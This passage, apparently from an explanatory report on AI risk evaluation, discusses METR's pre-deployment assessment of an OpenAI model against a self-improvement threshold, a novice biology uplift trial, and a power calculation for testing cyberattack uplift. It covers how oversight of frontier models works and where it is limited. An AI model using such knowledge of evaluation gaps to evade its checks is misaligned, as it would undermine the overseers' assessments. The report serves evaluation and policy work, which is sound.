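METR didn't regard any of the three figures as robust. It relied instead on other benchmark results, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded from these that the model wasn't far ahead of the best existing ones and didn't reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. In Kane's terms, METR had to use external evidence. Much of it came from the company under evaluation, whose communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's post. METR says that OpenAI didn't change METR's conclusions, but that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

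### A trial that surprised the experts

The METR evaluation left doubt about the score itself. For biological risks, models had clearly scored well, but it was uncertain whether a high score meant that they could help someone in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) notes that leading models were already outperforming experts on tests of biological knowledge, planning experiments and troubleshooting, but hardly anyone had checked whether this helped novices do the physical work. The few earlier hands-on studies had either involved no more than ten people or were brief.

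In the Active Site trial, 5.2% of novices with language models succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The difference wasn't statistically significant.

A panel of virologists could follow every recommendation in the testing Standards and still set a trigger on the mistaken assumption that a model with excellent test scores would be a great help in the laboratory. Their training records, ratings and survey answers would all look fine. A second panel of virologists would probably make the same assumption, and the two cut scores would agree.

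The trial also depended on good procedure. The researchers registered their design in advance, settled the statistical plan before they learned who had been in which group, and had independent judges assess the results. These steps kept them from changing the question to fit the results, much as a written plan does for a panel. But unlike a panel's cut score, the trial's result came from what the novices managed to do, so it could contradict what everyone expected.

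Even if the models had truly doubled the success rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have shown a significant difference less than a third of the time. A policy body setting a trigger in October 2026 can use this trial of mid-2025 models as a warning against inferring practical help from test scores, but not as evidence that current models are harmless.

Experiments like this are expensive to do well. In the hospital example, the performance standard was a model that raises a criminal group's chance of success from 5% to 15%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that increase at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about

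$$\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \,(0.05 \times 0.95 + 0.15 \times 0.85)}{(0.15 - 0.05)^2} \approx 137$$

teams with the model and another 137 without it. With five people in each team, that is 1,370 people attacking replica hospital networks for three months. Nobody is likely to pay for that every time a developer releases a model. Smaller experiments on single steps of an attack, such as finding a way into the network, would be more realistic, and the organisers could compare their results with what the panelists had assumed.
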